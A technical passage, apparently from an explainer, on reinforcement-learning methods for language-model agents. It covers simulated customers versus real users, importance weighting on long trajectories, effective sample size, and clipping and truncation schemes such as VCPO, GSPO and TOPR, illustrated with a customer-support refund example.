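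Hou and colleagues also simulated a change in what users want. The agent had to choose a writing style, and another language model rewarded first a cute style, then a melodramatic one and then a classical one. SAO adapted faster and settled at a higher reward than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. After each change, that average still reflected rewards for the old style. This test is closer to live use than the mathematics tests, although real customers' preferences don't all change at once.

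SAO can learn from prompts that never recur, but it needs a well-trained value model. Hou and colleagues pretrained theirs on a large dataset that is not public. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method without this pretraining and compared it with GRPO on a smaller model. At first, the reproduction's value model predicted rewards less accurately than always guessing the average reward would have. After 100 training steps, the reproduction trailed GRPO by 9.9 percentage points on mathematics without tools and by 6.0 points on problems that required a Python tool. After 500 steps, it trailed by 1.7 points without tools but led by 1.4 points with them.

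One remedy is to begin with several attempts per prompt. The agent initially learns from GRPO's advantages while the value model learns to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Training switches to single attempts once the value model's predictions are good enough. This improved early training, but it requires prompts that the trainer can replay. A shop could run this first stage in a sandbox, then switch to single attempts with real customers, though a value model trained on sandbox customers might be too optimistic about real ones.

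### Staging the ticket again

A trainer can still form the groups of attempts that GRPO needs by reconstructing the original situation. For the kettle ticket, this means restoring the order database to its state on the day of the complaint, loading the returns policy and replacing the payment system with a program that records refunds without moving money. The agent can then attempt the ticket many times.

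Some tools, such as a courier's tracking service, are hard to copy. A language model can imitate their responses, but its answers have to stay consistent. If the agent refunds $40, a later lookup must show that refund. A real database ensures this automatically, but a model's later responses can omit the refund.

Reconstruction works best where the environment is mostly software. Jackson and colleagues report that reproductions of coding environments have worked very well for training Cursor's agent, although some differences from real use remain. Customers are harder to reconstruct. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of models that imitate an agent's surroundings, treats simulated users as a separate problem because people are unpredictable and leave much unsaid. If the agent now asks the kettle's buyer for a photo, the simulator has to make up whether the buyer has one and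 how much the request annoys them.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative. The agent solved 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Part of the difference is in how people and simulators write. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In a small trial, the researchers described these differences to a simulator and asked it to behave more like a person. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

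The automatic grader also introduced errors. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Repeating such a task gives GRPO more rewards to compare, but the comparison may still favour the wrong reply.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people in four countries to play the customer on 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent solved moderately difficult tasks 39.0% of the time, compared with 60% with simulated customers. It solved the hardest tasks 30.8% of the time with American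 participants and never with simulated customers. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because each difficulty level had only three tasks, with five simulated runs of each.

Simulated results also differed from real users' results more for some groups than for others. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent already succeeded less often with the latter group, and training only on such simulators would give it less relevant practice for serving them.

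Better general models are not always better simulators. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message. The largest model solved 96.8% of a set of school mathematics problems but almost never wrote a plausible reaction when it always chose its most likely next token. Random sampling produced plausible reactions more often, up to 22% of the time on those problems for a smaller model in the same family. Many of the failed messages repeated the question. The researchers did not ask the models to play a user, so this test probably understates what a prompted simulator can do.

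Training can make simulated users more realistic. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a small model rewarded for writing messages that were hard to distinguish from a real user's. A language-model judge rated its messages as more human-like than those of models trained in other ways. GPT-5, which did not have this training, was only slightly more human-like than the small model was before training.

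### Whether practice with simulated users helps real ones

An unrealistic simulator might still teach useful skills. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant with GRPO and changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages from real users. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

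The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards from its simulated user, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages 58.1% of the time (±3.8 percentage points).

The researchers also used an automatic test based on real conversations to compare more simulators:

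| Simulated user during training | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model with assigned personalities | 61.3% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |
| Larger model trained on real users' messages | 75.0% |

A larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement. Realistic users helped most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. Customer service has elements of both, since a refund is either correct or not, but the agent may have to get the relevant facts from an impatient customer. The experiment covered ordinary chat, however, and the assistants used no tools.

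Newer evidence for agents comes only from simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a simulator trained on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. In eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did so with all nine simulated users in the final test, none of which appeared in training. The agents therefore probably learned more than how to handle one simulator, but all nine simulated users could differ from people in the same ways.

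Simulation lets an inexperienced agent make mistaken refunds without costing anyone money, and it lets the trainer repeat a rare complaint as often as necessary. No calculation on live data can offer these advantages. But Jackson and colleagues object that simulating users "unavoidably introduces modeling error". This error is harder to remove than the noise from a poor baseline, which averages out over enough on-policy tickets. If a simulated customer patiently answers five unnecessary questions, the agent gets the full reward, and more practice strengthens the habit. The trainer can find the mistake only by observing the agent with real customers, who may leave after the second question.

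## Importance weighting and why it fails on long interactions

A trainer who distrusts simulated customers can use records of real ones instead. Most of those records come from an older version of the agent, which handled tickets differently. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving a conversation more weight if the current model is more likely than the older one to write the agent's side of it, and less if it is less likely. The correction is exact on average and needs no model of how customers behave. But on long conversations, a few records can receive nearly all the weight, and training on them can ruin the model.

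### Deriving the weight

The average reward of the current policy $\pi$ is a sum over all possible trajectories, each counted as often as that policy would produce it:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The log contains trajectories from the behaviour policy $\mu$ instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by $p_\mu(\tau)$ turns the sum into an average over the log:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau p_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[w(\tau)\,R(\tau)\right]$$

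The ratio $w(\tau)$ is the importance weight. Statisticians already used such ratios before *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) presented several ways to apply them to reinforcement learning.

The ratio appears to require the probability of everything the customer wrote. Written out in full, the probability of a trajectory is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

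where $s_1$ is the first prompt, including the ticket, $a_t$ is the agent's output at step $t$, and $o_t$ is the tool result or customer message that follows. Only the factors with $\pi$ depend on the model. The others are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

We don't know how likely the kettle's buyer was to answer "yes, to my card", but that probability is the same whichever version of the agent asked the question, so it cancels out of the weight. The trainer can therefore calculate the weight by running the current model over the recorded text, without contacting the customer again. To train on the log, the trainer multiplies each trajectory's contribution to the policy gradient by its weight.

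This repairs the earlier example in which an old log reversed the direction of learning. The older model investigated 80 of 100 hard tickets and refused 20, while the current model would choose each option half the time. If the models differ only in that choice, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an investigation and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a refusal. Multiplying the older model's total advantages by these weights gives:

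| Baseline | Total for investigating | Total for refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −26.00 × 0.625 = −16.25 | −9.00 × 2.5 = −22.50 | +6.25 |
| 0.20 | +2.00 × 0.625 = +1.25 | −2.00 × 2.5 = −5.00 | +6.25 |

The current model's own replies gave exactly these totals. Training now favours investigation, as it should, whichever baseline is used.

### What the correction requires

The denominators have to be the probabilities the serving software used when it picked the tokens. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA method for training agents on single attempts, therefore stores them with each trajectory. If recomputed values were off by 0.1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would change by a factor of 2.7. Precup and colleagues also devised a method that doesn't need these probabilities, and it was usually the most accurate in their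 tests. But it needs an estimated value for every available action, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

The older model must also have had some chance of doing anything the current model might do. Suppose the current model asks for a photo on 30% of tickets and the older model never did. The log contains no such requests, so the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, and the estimate leaves out the 30% of tickets where the current model would ask for a photo. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but serving software often excludes the least likely tokens, which has the same effect. Very small probabilities also cause problems. If the older model asked for a photo once in 10,000 tickets, a log of 1,000 tickets will probably contain no example, and if it does contain one, that ticket gets a weight of 3,000.

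Importance weighting assumes that customers and tools respond as they did when the shop recorded the log. A new returns policy, a redesigned payment tool or the Christmas rush changes the probabilities of their responses, so those probabilities no longer cancel. This change can't be detected from the weights, which contain only the model's probabilities. Unrecorded facts about individual customers, such as earlier phone calls, are less of a problem because their effect cancels unless they influenced which model received the ticket.

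Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, also require that the policy under evaluation not depend on the records used to evaluate it. Training easily breaks this condition. After several updates on Monday's conversations, the model is more likely to repeat replies that succeeded on Monday, including those that succeeded by luck, so the weighted average of Monday's rewards will be too high.

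### Small differences multiply

The weight is the product of one factor for each token the agent wrote. If the current model gives each of 1,000 recorded tokens a probability 1% higher than the older model did, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 1/23,000.

The problem remains when some ratios are above 1 and others below, as happens in real updates. Suppose the ratio at every token is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. The ratio averages 1, and its square averages (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01. If the tokens are independent, the squared weight of a 1,000-token trajectory averages $1.01^{1000}$, again about 21,000. A typical trajectory has a weight of about 0.007, and a few trajectories with enormous weights bring the average up to 1.

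In a large batch, the share of the data that remains useful is about one divided by the average squared weight:

| Average squared ratio per token | Typical change in a token's probability | Useful share at 100 tokens | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1.001 | 3% | 90% | 37% | 1/22,000 |
| 1.01 | 10% | 37% | 1/21,000 | Practically none |

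A ticket with five replies of 200 tokens has 1,000 tokens, and coding agents often write far more. Tokens in real text are not independent, so these figures are only illustrations, but the rapid growth is a general problem. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some assumptions, the variance of the weighted estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. Researchers call this the "curse of horizon".

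*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) observes that the weight typically shrinks as a trajectory gets longer, and describes this as a benefit because it encourages a model to reason more concisely. The effect is less desirable for a support agent, because most long and difficult tickets would have almost no influence on training, while a few could have far too much.

### Effective sample size

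Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted batch. For $B$ trajectories with weights $w_1,\dots,w_B$, the usual formula is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(w_1+\dots+w_B)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_B^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $B$, the number of trajectories, when all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 when one trajectory dominates. Suppose four tickets have weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 3. The weights add up to 4 and their squares to 9.42, so the effective sample size is 16/9.42, or about 1.7. The shop has slightly less information than two equally weighted tickets would provide, because one ticket carries three quarters of the total weight.

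*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective sample size to approximate the noise in a weighted gradient. If the weights and gradients are only weakly related, the weighted gradient's variance is about the variance of a single trajectory's gradient divided by the effective sample size.

A high effective sample size can be misleading because the formula depends only on the weights' relative sizes. If all four weights were 0.01, the effective sample size would be 4, even though the current model would be far less likely to produce these conversations than the model that generated them. The value can also be high because a batch happens to contain none of the rare trajectories that would receive enormous weights.

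### Other ways to use the weights

Several methods avoid multiplying the whole reward by the whole weight. The papers that introduced them estimate a policy's average reward, but the same noise affects gradients.

#### Weights for individual steps

Precup and colleagues shortened the product for rewards that arrive during an interaction. A reward at step $t$ cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, so it needs only the ratios up to that step:

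$$\hat V=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k\mid s_k)}\right)r_t$$

The omitted ratios average 1, so leaving them out does not change the average estimate. If the kettle agent earned one reward for looking up the right order and another for the correct refund, the first reward would need only the ratio for the lookup. But if the only reward comes at the end, as it does for many agents, the estimate is the same as before. Even with earlier rewards, the shorter products do not always reduce the variance, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019).

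Many training systems for language models go further and multiply each token's gradient only by that token's own ratio. This keeps the weights from exploding, but it corrects only for the agent's next choice in a given situation, not for how often the agent reaches that situation. In an earlier example, the old agent skipped the order lookup in half of its attempts, and the current agent skips it in a tenth. With separate token weights, half of the data on later steps would still come from conversations without a lookup.

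Hu and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting error. For advantages between −1 and 1, it is

$$2\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\right)^2$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the two policies at token $t$, measured as the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. If the difference is 0.01% at each of 1,000 tokens, the error in the average reward is at most 0.02. If it is 0.1%, the limit is 2, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Doubling the length quadruples the limit, whereas the variance of the full weights can grow exponentially.

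The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. Hu and colleagues used separate token weights to train a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. The model made one attempt per problem and trained on data about eight updates old. After 800 updates, it averaged 67.1% on three test sets, compared with 60.3% for a model trained with GRPO on data only about one update old. The method also discarded trajectories on which the model had changed too much. Without this filter, accuracy in a long run with a smaller model stopped improving after about 4,000 updates.

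#### Self-normalized weights

Another estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose four conversations have weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 12, and only the last one earned a reward of 1. The ordinary estimate of the average reward is 12/4 = 3, even though no reward can exceed 1. The self-normalized estimate is 12/13.5, or about 0.89. Precup and colleagues tested both estimators on 100 small, randomly constructed environments and found the self-normalized one much more accurate.

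The disadvantage of self-normalization is a bias that disappears only as the log grows. With a single conversation, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that conversation's reward, with no correction for the change of model. Self-normalization keeps the estimate within a plausible range but adds no information, and the estimate of 0.89 still depends almost entirely on one customer.

#### Doubly robust estimates

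Jiang and Li combine importance weights with a model that predicts rewards. For a single step with importance ratio $\rho$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s)+\rho\left(r-\hat R(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\hat R(s,a)$ is the predicted reward for the reply in the log, and $\hat V(s)$ is the average prediction over the replies the current model might write. The trainer can calculate that average without involving the customer by sampling new replies and scoring them with the reward model.

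The weight now multiplies only the prediction error. Suppose the average prediction is 0.8, and the logged reply had a predicted reward of 0.9, an actual reward of 1 and a weight of 5. The estimate is 0.8 + 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.3, whereas the ordinary weighted reward is 5 × 1 = 5. For longer interactions, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end.

Statisticians call such estimates doubly robust because, with enough data, they are correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. The trainer must get the predictions from separate data, either a part of the log set aside for this purpose or another log.

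Good predictions cannot remove the randomness in how customers respond. Two buyers may react differently to the same refund message, and a large weight multiplies the difference. Jiang and Li show that the variance may remain large even with perfect predictions if rewards or responses are random enough. They also prove that, in certain cases, their estimate has the lowest possible variance for an unbiased estimate. To reduce the variance further in those cases, the trainer would need more data, a model closer to the old one, or some tolerance for bias.

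### How training collapses

Huang and colleagues studied how these noisy weights affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, using attempts up to 10 updates old. Each batch had 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 problems. They used whole-trajectory weights capped at 8, the cap that had delayed collapse longest among those they tried.

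The effective sample size fell first. Then the divergence between the model that produced the data and the model being trained rose sharply, and training reward and accuracy on separate test problems dropped. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a smaller model on school mathematics. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the smaller model's accuracy fell to nearly zero within about 50 updates.

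A feedback loop could explain this order. When a few attempts dominate a batch, the update mostly reflects their peculiarities. A large update of this kind moves the model further from the one that produced the queued data, so the next batch has even more uneven weights. The order alone does not prove that the low effective sample size caused the collapse, but Huang and colleagues also tested two changes meant to reduce the noise, and both made training more stable.

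#### Smaller steps for less reliable batches

They call the resulting method Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO). Its first component reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, when the effective sample size falls:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}/B}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate, and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is $\text{ESS}/B$ measured on data from the current model. The square root comes from a common rule of thumb for scaling the learning rate with batch size. If a batch of 512 attempts had an effective sample size of 32 and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ were 1, the training step would be a quarter of its usual size. VCPO keeps the upper limit on the weights used for training, but it calculates the effective sample size from the weights before they are limited, so that the limit doesn't hide a low effective sample size.

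Training–inference mismatch can make the weights uneven even without policy lag, which puts the reference value below 1. Huang and colleagues used 1.0 for the mathematics runs described above but 0.55 for a test in which the model wrote up to about 12,000 tokens and called a tool several times. In that test, even the newest data had lost almost half its effective sample size.

#### A baseline for weighted data

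The second component chooses the baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of attempt $i$'s log-probability, and $\lVert g_i\rVert$ is its length, which measures how strongly the attempt would change the model. Attempts with large weights and large gradients cause most of the noise, so the formula sets the baseline close to their rewards.

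In the earlier example, four tickets have weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 3. Suppose only the last one succeeded and their gradients have equal lengths. With the ordinary mean reward of 0.25 as the baseline, the successful ticket contributes 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 times its gradient. With $b^*=9/9.42\approx0.96$, it contributes only about 0.13 times its gradient. This prevents one ticket from moving the model far, but the model also learns very little from that ticket's success.

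This baseline does not require several attempts at the same prompt, so a shop could in principle calculate it from a batch of different customers' tickets. But Huang and colleagues used 8 or 16 attempts per problem, and using a single baseline for easy and hard tickets would add noise. Computing the gradient lengths increased training time per update by 19% and memory use by 14%.

#### Results at longer lags

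VCPO matched or exceeded training on fresh data in all three comparisons, with less computing time:

| Test | Maximum lag | Accuracy with fresh data | Accuracy with VCPO | GPU hours, fresh data | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 updates | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 10 updates | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 with tool calls | 2 updates | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

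In a separate stress test, training remained stable with data up to 128 updates old and matched the result of training on fresh data. The test with tool calls, which most resembles an agent's work, used data only two updates old because its trajectories were longer and contained more unusual text. Even with data that recent, training with capped weights alone collapsed.

These results show that a trainer can use old attempts at problems that can be repeated and graded automatically. They are weaker evidence for live conversations, partly because customers are less predictable. VCPO also makes a bad batch less harmful without recovering the information the batch has lost. If one conversation dominated every batch of 512, the model would take steps about 4% of the usual size, each based mostly on one customer.

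The number of updates is also a poor measure of how different two models are, because at a low learning rate even 128 updates may change a model only slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models on mathematics with standard GRPO, varying the learning rate and how often the model that generated the data received new weights. Whether training collapsed depended approximately on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between these refreshes, so doubling the interval required roughly halving the learning rate to avoid collapse.

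Lowering the learning rate too little only delayed the collapse. With a refresh every 32 updates, training collapsed after 32 updates at a rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$. At $8\times10^{-8}$, only slightly lower, the larger model remained stable for about 1,400 updates. Some runs improved before they collapsed. A shop that tested its settings for a week could therefore mistake a delayed failure for a stable system.

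Huang and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times lower without VCPO's other changes. Training became more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. This result favours adjusting the step size to each batch over using small steps throughout.

#### Reducing the weights instead of the step

In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) replace each weight $w$ with $w^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the weights are unchanged, and at $\alpha=0$ they are all equal. For each group of attempts at one prompt, the method uses the largest $\alpha$ that reaches the chosen effective sample size.

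With $\alpha=0.5$, the weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 3 become about 0.32, 0.63, 0.71 and 1.73, and the effective sample size rises from 1.7 to 2.9. But the new weights correct only partly for the change of model. They correspond to a policy between the old and current ones.

After training with this method at a lag of 32 updates, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 44.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 42.3% for the best of the other methods tested. The comparison did not include VCPO. But the method also divides each weight by the average for its prompt. A live ticket has only one attempt, so its weight always becomes 1 and the correction disappears.

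### Old data and less varied behaviour

Training can also deteriorate before it collapses, as the policy's entropy falls. Entropy is high when a policy spreads probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on data of different ages. Entropy and training both remained steady with fresh data, but with older data entropy fell faster and training became less stable.

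The kettle agent's probabilities of 70% for a refund, 20% for a photo request and 10% for a refusal have an entropy of 0.80, using natural logarithms. If the policy shifted to 91%, 7% and 2%, its entropy would fall to about 0.35. The agent would then request photos about a third as often, whether or not photos helped.

Xi and colleagues identify two causes. First, tokens with negative advantages outnumbered those with positive ones and contributed more to the updates, partly because the model wrote longer answers to problems it failed to solve. Second, GRPO sets fixed limits on importance weights. Tokens with very high or very low weights tend to be unlikely ones, so the limits prevented many successful but unlikely tokens from becoming more likely. Training continued to reinforce successful tokens that were already likely, which concentrated the probabilities further.

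Their method, BAPO, adjusts the limits for each batch to try to get at least 40% of the training signal from successful attempts, and this kept entropy steadier. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO reached 87.1% on AIME 2024 and 80.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.6% and 78.8% with ordinary GRPO. These gains are modest and come from repeatable mathematics problems, so the entropy measurements are more relevant to live agents than the scores.

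For a live agent, less varied behaviour also makes later logs less useful. A shop that trains its agent on old conversations may end up with one that almost never asks for a photo. If damaged deliveries later become common and photos become useful, the recent log will contain hardly any photo requests, and those few will have very large weights. The agent would have to try photo requests with real customers again before the shop could learn whether they work.

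## Truncated, clipped and masked weights

Importance weights are largest for replies that the older agent rarely wrote and the current agent favours. Most training systems truncate, clip or mask these weights. Truncation replaces any weight above a maximum with that maximum. Clipping stops a token from contributing once its probability has moved far enough, and masking leaves out tokens with extreme weights. All three reduce noise, but they also bring back some of the bias that the weights were supposed to remove.

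### Four tokens under three rules

Suppose an old conversation about the kettle contains four tokens with importance ratios of 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 3. The current model is less likely than the old model to write the first two and more likely to write the last two. All four have a positive advantage if the conversation went well and a negative one if it went badly.

Truncation at 2 reduces only the ratio of 3. A mask that accepts ratios between 0.5 and 2 removes the tokens at 0.4 and 3. Clipping also takes the advantage into account. It comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm on which GRPO builds, which maximizes this quantity for each token:

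$$\min\left(r_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's ratio and $A_t$ is its advantage. The clip function moves a ratio outside the limits to the nearest limit, and $\varepsilon$ is often about 0.2. At that value, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2 has zero gradient, because raising its probability further doesn't change the result. The gradient is also zero for a token with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8.

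The table shows how much weight each rule gives to each token's gradient:

| Ratio | Truncation at 2 | Mask outside 0.5–2 | Clipping, positive advantage | Clipping, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

PPO thus blocks an update only if it would move a token's probability further from the old model's. If a token has become three times as likely and the conversation failed, PPO still lets the update reduce the token's probability, with the full weight of three. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that such weights have no upper limit when the advantage is negative.

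The cost in bias is visible in the earlier example of the hard tickets. The older model's investigations had a weight of 0.625 and its refusals a weight of 2.5. With the badly chosen baseline of 0.55, the totals become:

| Treatment of the weights | Total for investigating | Total for refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −16.25 | −22.50 | +6.25 |
| Truncated at 2 | −16.25 | −18.00 | +1.75 |
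| Truncated at 1 | −16.25 | −9.00 | −7.25 |
| Masked above 2 | −16.25 | 0 | −16.25 |

Investigating is the better choice, but training favours it only when the difference is positive. With a baseline of 0.20, training would favour it in every row. The choice of baseline therefore matters again when the weights are limited.

### One weight per token or one per reply

GRPO gives each token its own weight. Zheng, Liu and colleagues object that each weight is based on a single sample from its next-token distribution, so it adds noise without correcting the distribution, and the noise builds up over long replies. They also argue that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is normally the whole reply. The single-sample objection is weaker than it looks, because a whole reply is also one sample, and a large batch averages out the noise either way. A more serious problem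 is that separate token weights don't account for how the agent reached each situation.

Their method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the full weight is about 21,000, but $s$ is only 1.01. GSPO then clips $s$ as PPO clips a token ratio, but with much narrower limits; Zheng, Liu and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. These limits correspond to full weights of about 0.74 and 1.5 for a reply of 1,000 tokens, and about 0.05 and 55 for one of 10,000, so they allow the full weight of a longer reply to move much further from 1.

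In the GSPO paper's test on a model with 30 billion parameters, GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster. The model was a mixture of experts, and about 10% of the sub-networks it used for the same reply changed with each update, which made the token ratios swing widely. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a record of the original sub-network choices to train properly. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* describes a related remedy that records the serving software's choices and repeats them in training. This reduces the mismatch between serving and training, so the weights have less to correct.

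### Six rules

The table compares six ways of limiting weights. In it, $r$ is the ratio for one token, $w$ is the product of all the ratios in a reply, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

| Method | Unit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | Whole reply | Use $w^{1/T}$ and clip it at narrow limits |
| CISPO | Token | Limit $r$, but keep the token's gradient |
| IcePop | Token | Clip for policy lag, and mask tokens on which serving and training software disagree |
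| M2PO | Token | Mask extreme tokens to limit the average of $(\log r)^2$ |
| TOPR | Whole reply | Use 1 for successes, and $w$ truncated at 1 for failures |
| VESPO | Whole reply | Use $w^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-w)}$, with different constants for successes and failures |

A token with a positive advantage and a probability ratio of 3 contributes nothing to the update under PPO, whereas CISPO caps its weight and still learns from it. CISPO therefore keeps useful data that PPO discards, but it can also keep raising the token's probability past the point where PPO would stop.

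*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) introduced M2PO, which uses a measure of the whole batch. *Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO)* (Ma, 2025) gives this measure as the average squared logarithm of the ratios. Squaring prevents rises and falls in probability from cancelling out. For the four tokens above, the measure is about 0.56, and masking the token with a ratio of 3 reduces it to 0.34. The project page for *Prosperity before Collapse* reports that models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters trained stably on data at least 256 updates old and matched the accuracy of training on fresh data.

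*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) supports the idea that ordinary clipping discards useful old data. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored fast early learning, but training later collapsed. The paper traces the collapse to tokens with negative advantages that the current model was already unlikely to write. PPO's usual lower limit blocks updates from these tokens, so it may be better to loosen the limits for successes than for failures.

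### Different weights for successes and failures

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on old failures is dangerous. Without weights, training lowers the logarithm of a failed reply's probability, which has no lower bound. Training keeps lowering it long after the model has stopped writing the reply, which can eventually ruin the model. With fresh data the problem corrects itself, because a reply the model no longer writes drops out of the data.

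TOPR weights each failed reply by $w$, the current model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's, and caps that weight at 1. If the current model is a hundred times less likely than the old one to write a failed reply, that reply gets a weight of 0.01. Successful replies always get a weight of 1. Ordinary weights would give little influence to successes that the current model is unlikely to write, and these are often the most useful ones to learn from.

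The drawback is that the current agent learns to imitate the older agent's successes in proportion to how often they occur in the log, whether or not it would reach those situations itself. The rule also depends on the sign of the reward, so if a shop records failures as 0, the agent learns nothing from them unless the shop changes them to −1 or subtracts a baseline.

ROME, an agent model with 30 billion parameters, uses a version of this rule adapted to tool use. Its developers divide each attempt into chunks that typically end in a tool call. Chunks from successful attempts keep their full weight, apart from a discount for those further from the end. For a chunk from a failed attempt, the weight is the geometric mean of its token ratios, truncated at 1. The developers also exclude from training any chunk whose probability is much higher under the training software than it was under the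 serving software.

The kettle agent's order lookup and refund would thus have separate weights. This is a compromise between weighting single tokens, most of which have no effect outside the conversation, and weighting a whole attempt, which mixes many decisions. ROME's developers also discard attempts spoiled by faults such as failed tool calls, then start again from the same state. A shop could discard a spoiled conversation but couldn't ask the customer to repeat it.

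Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, replace the sharp limits with a smooth curve. They look for a set of weights that stays close to the recorded data, leans towards the current policy and limits the variance. The solution has the form in the table. They use $c_1=2$ and $c_2=3$ for positive advantages and the reverse for negative ones, which gives the following weights:

| Full weight $w$ | TOPR, success | TOPR, failure | VESPO, success | VESPO, failure |
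|---|---|---|---|---|
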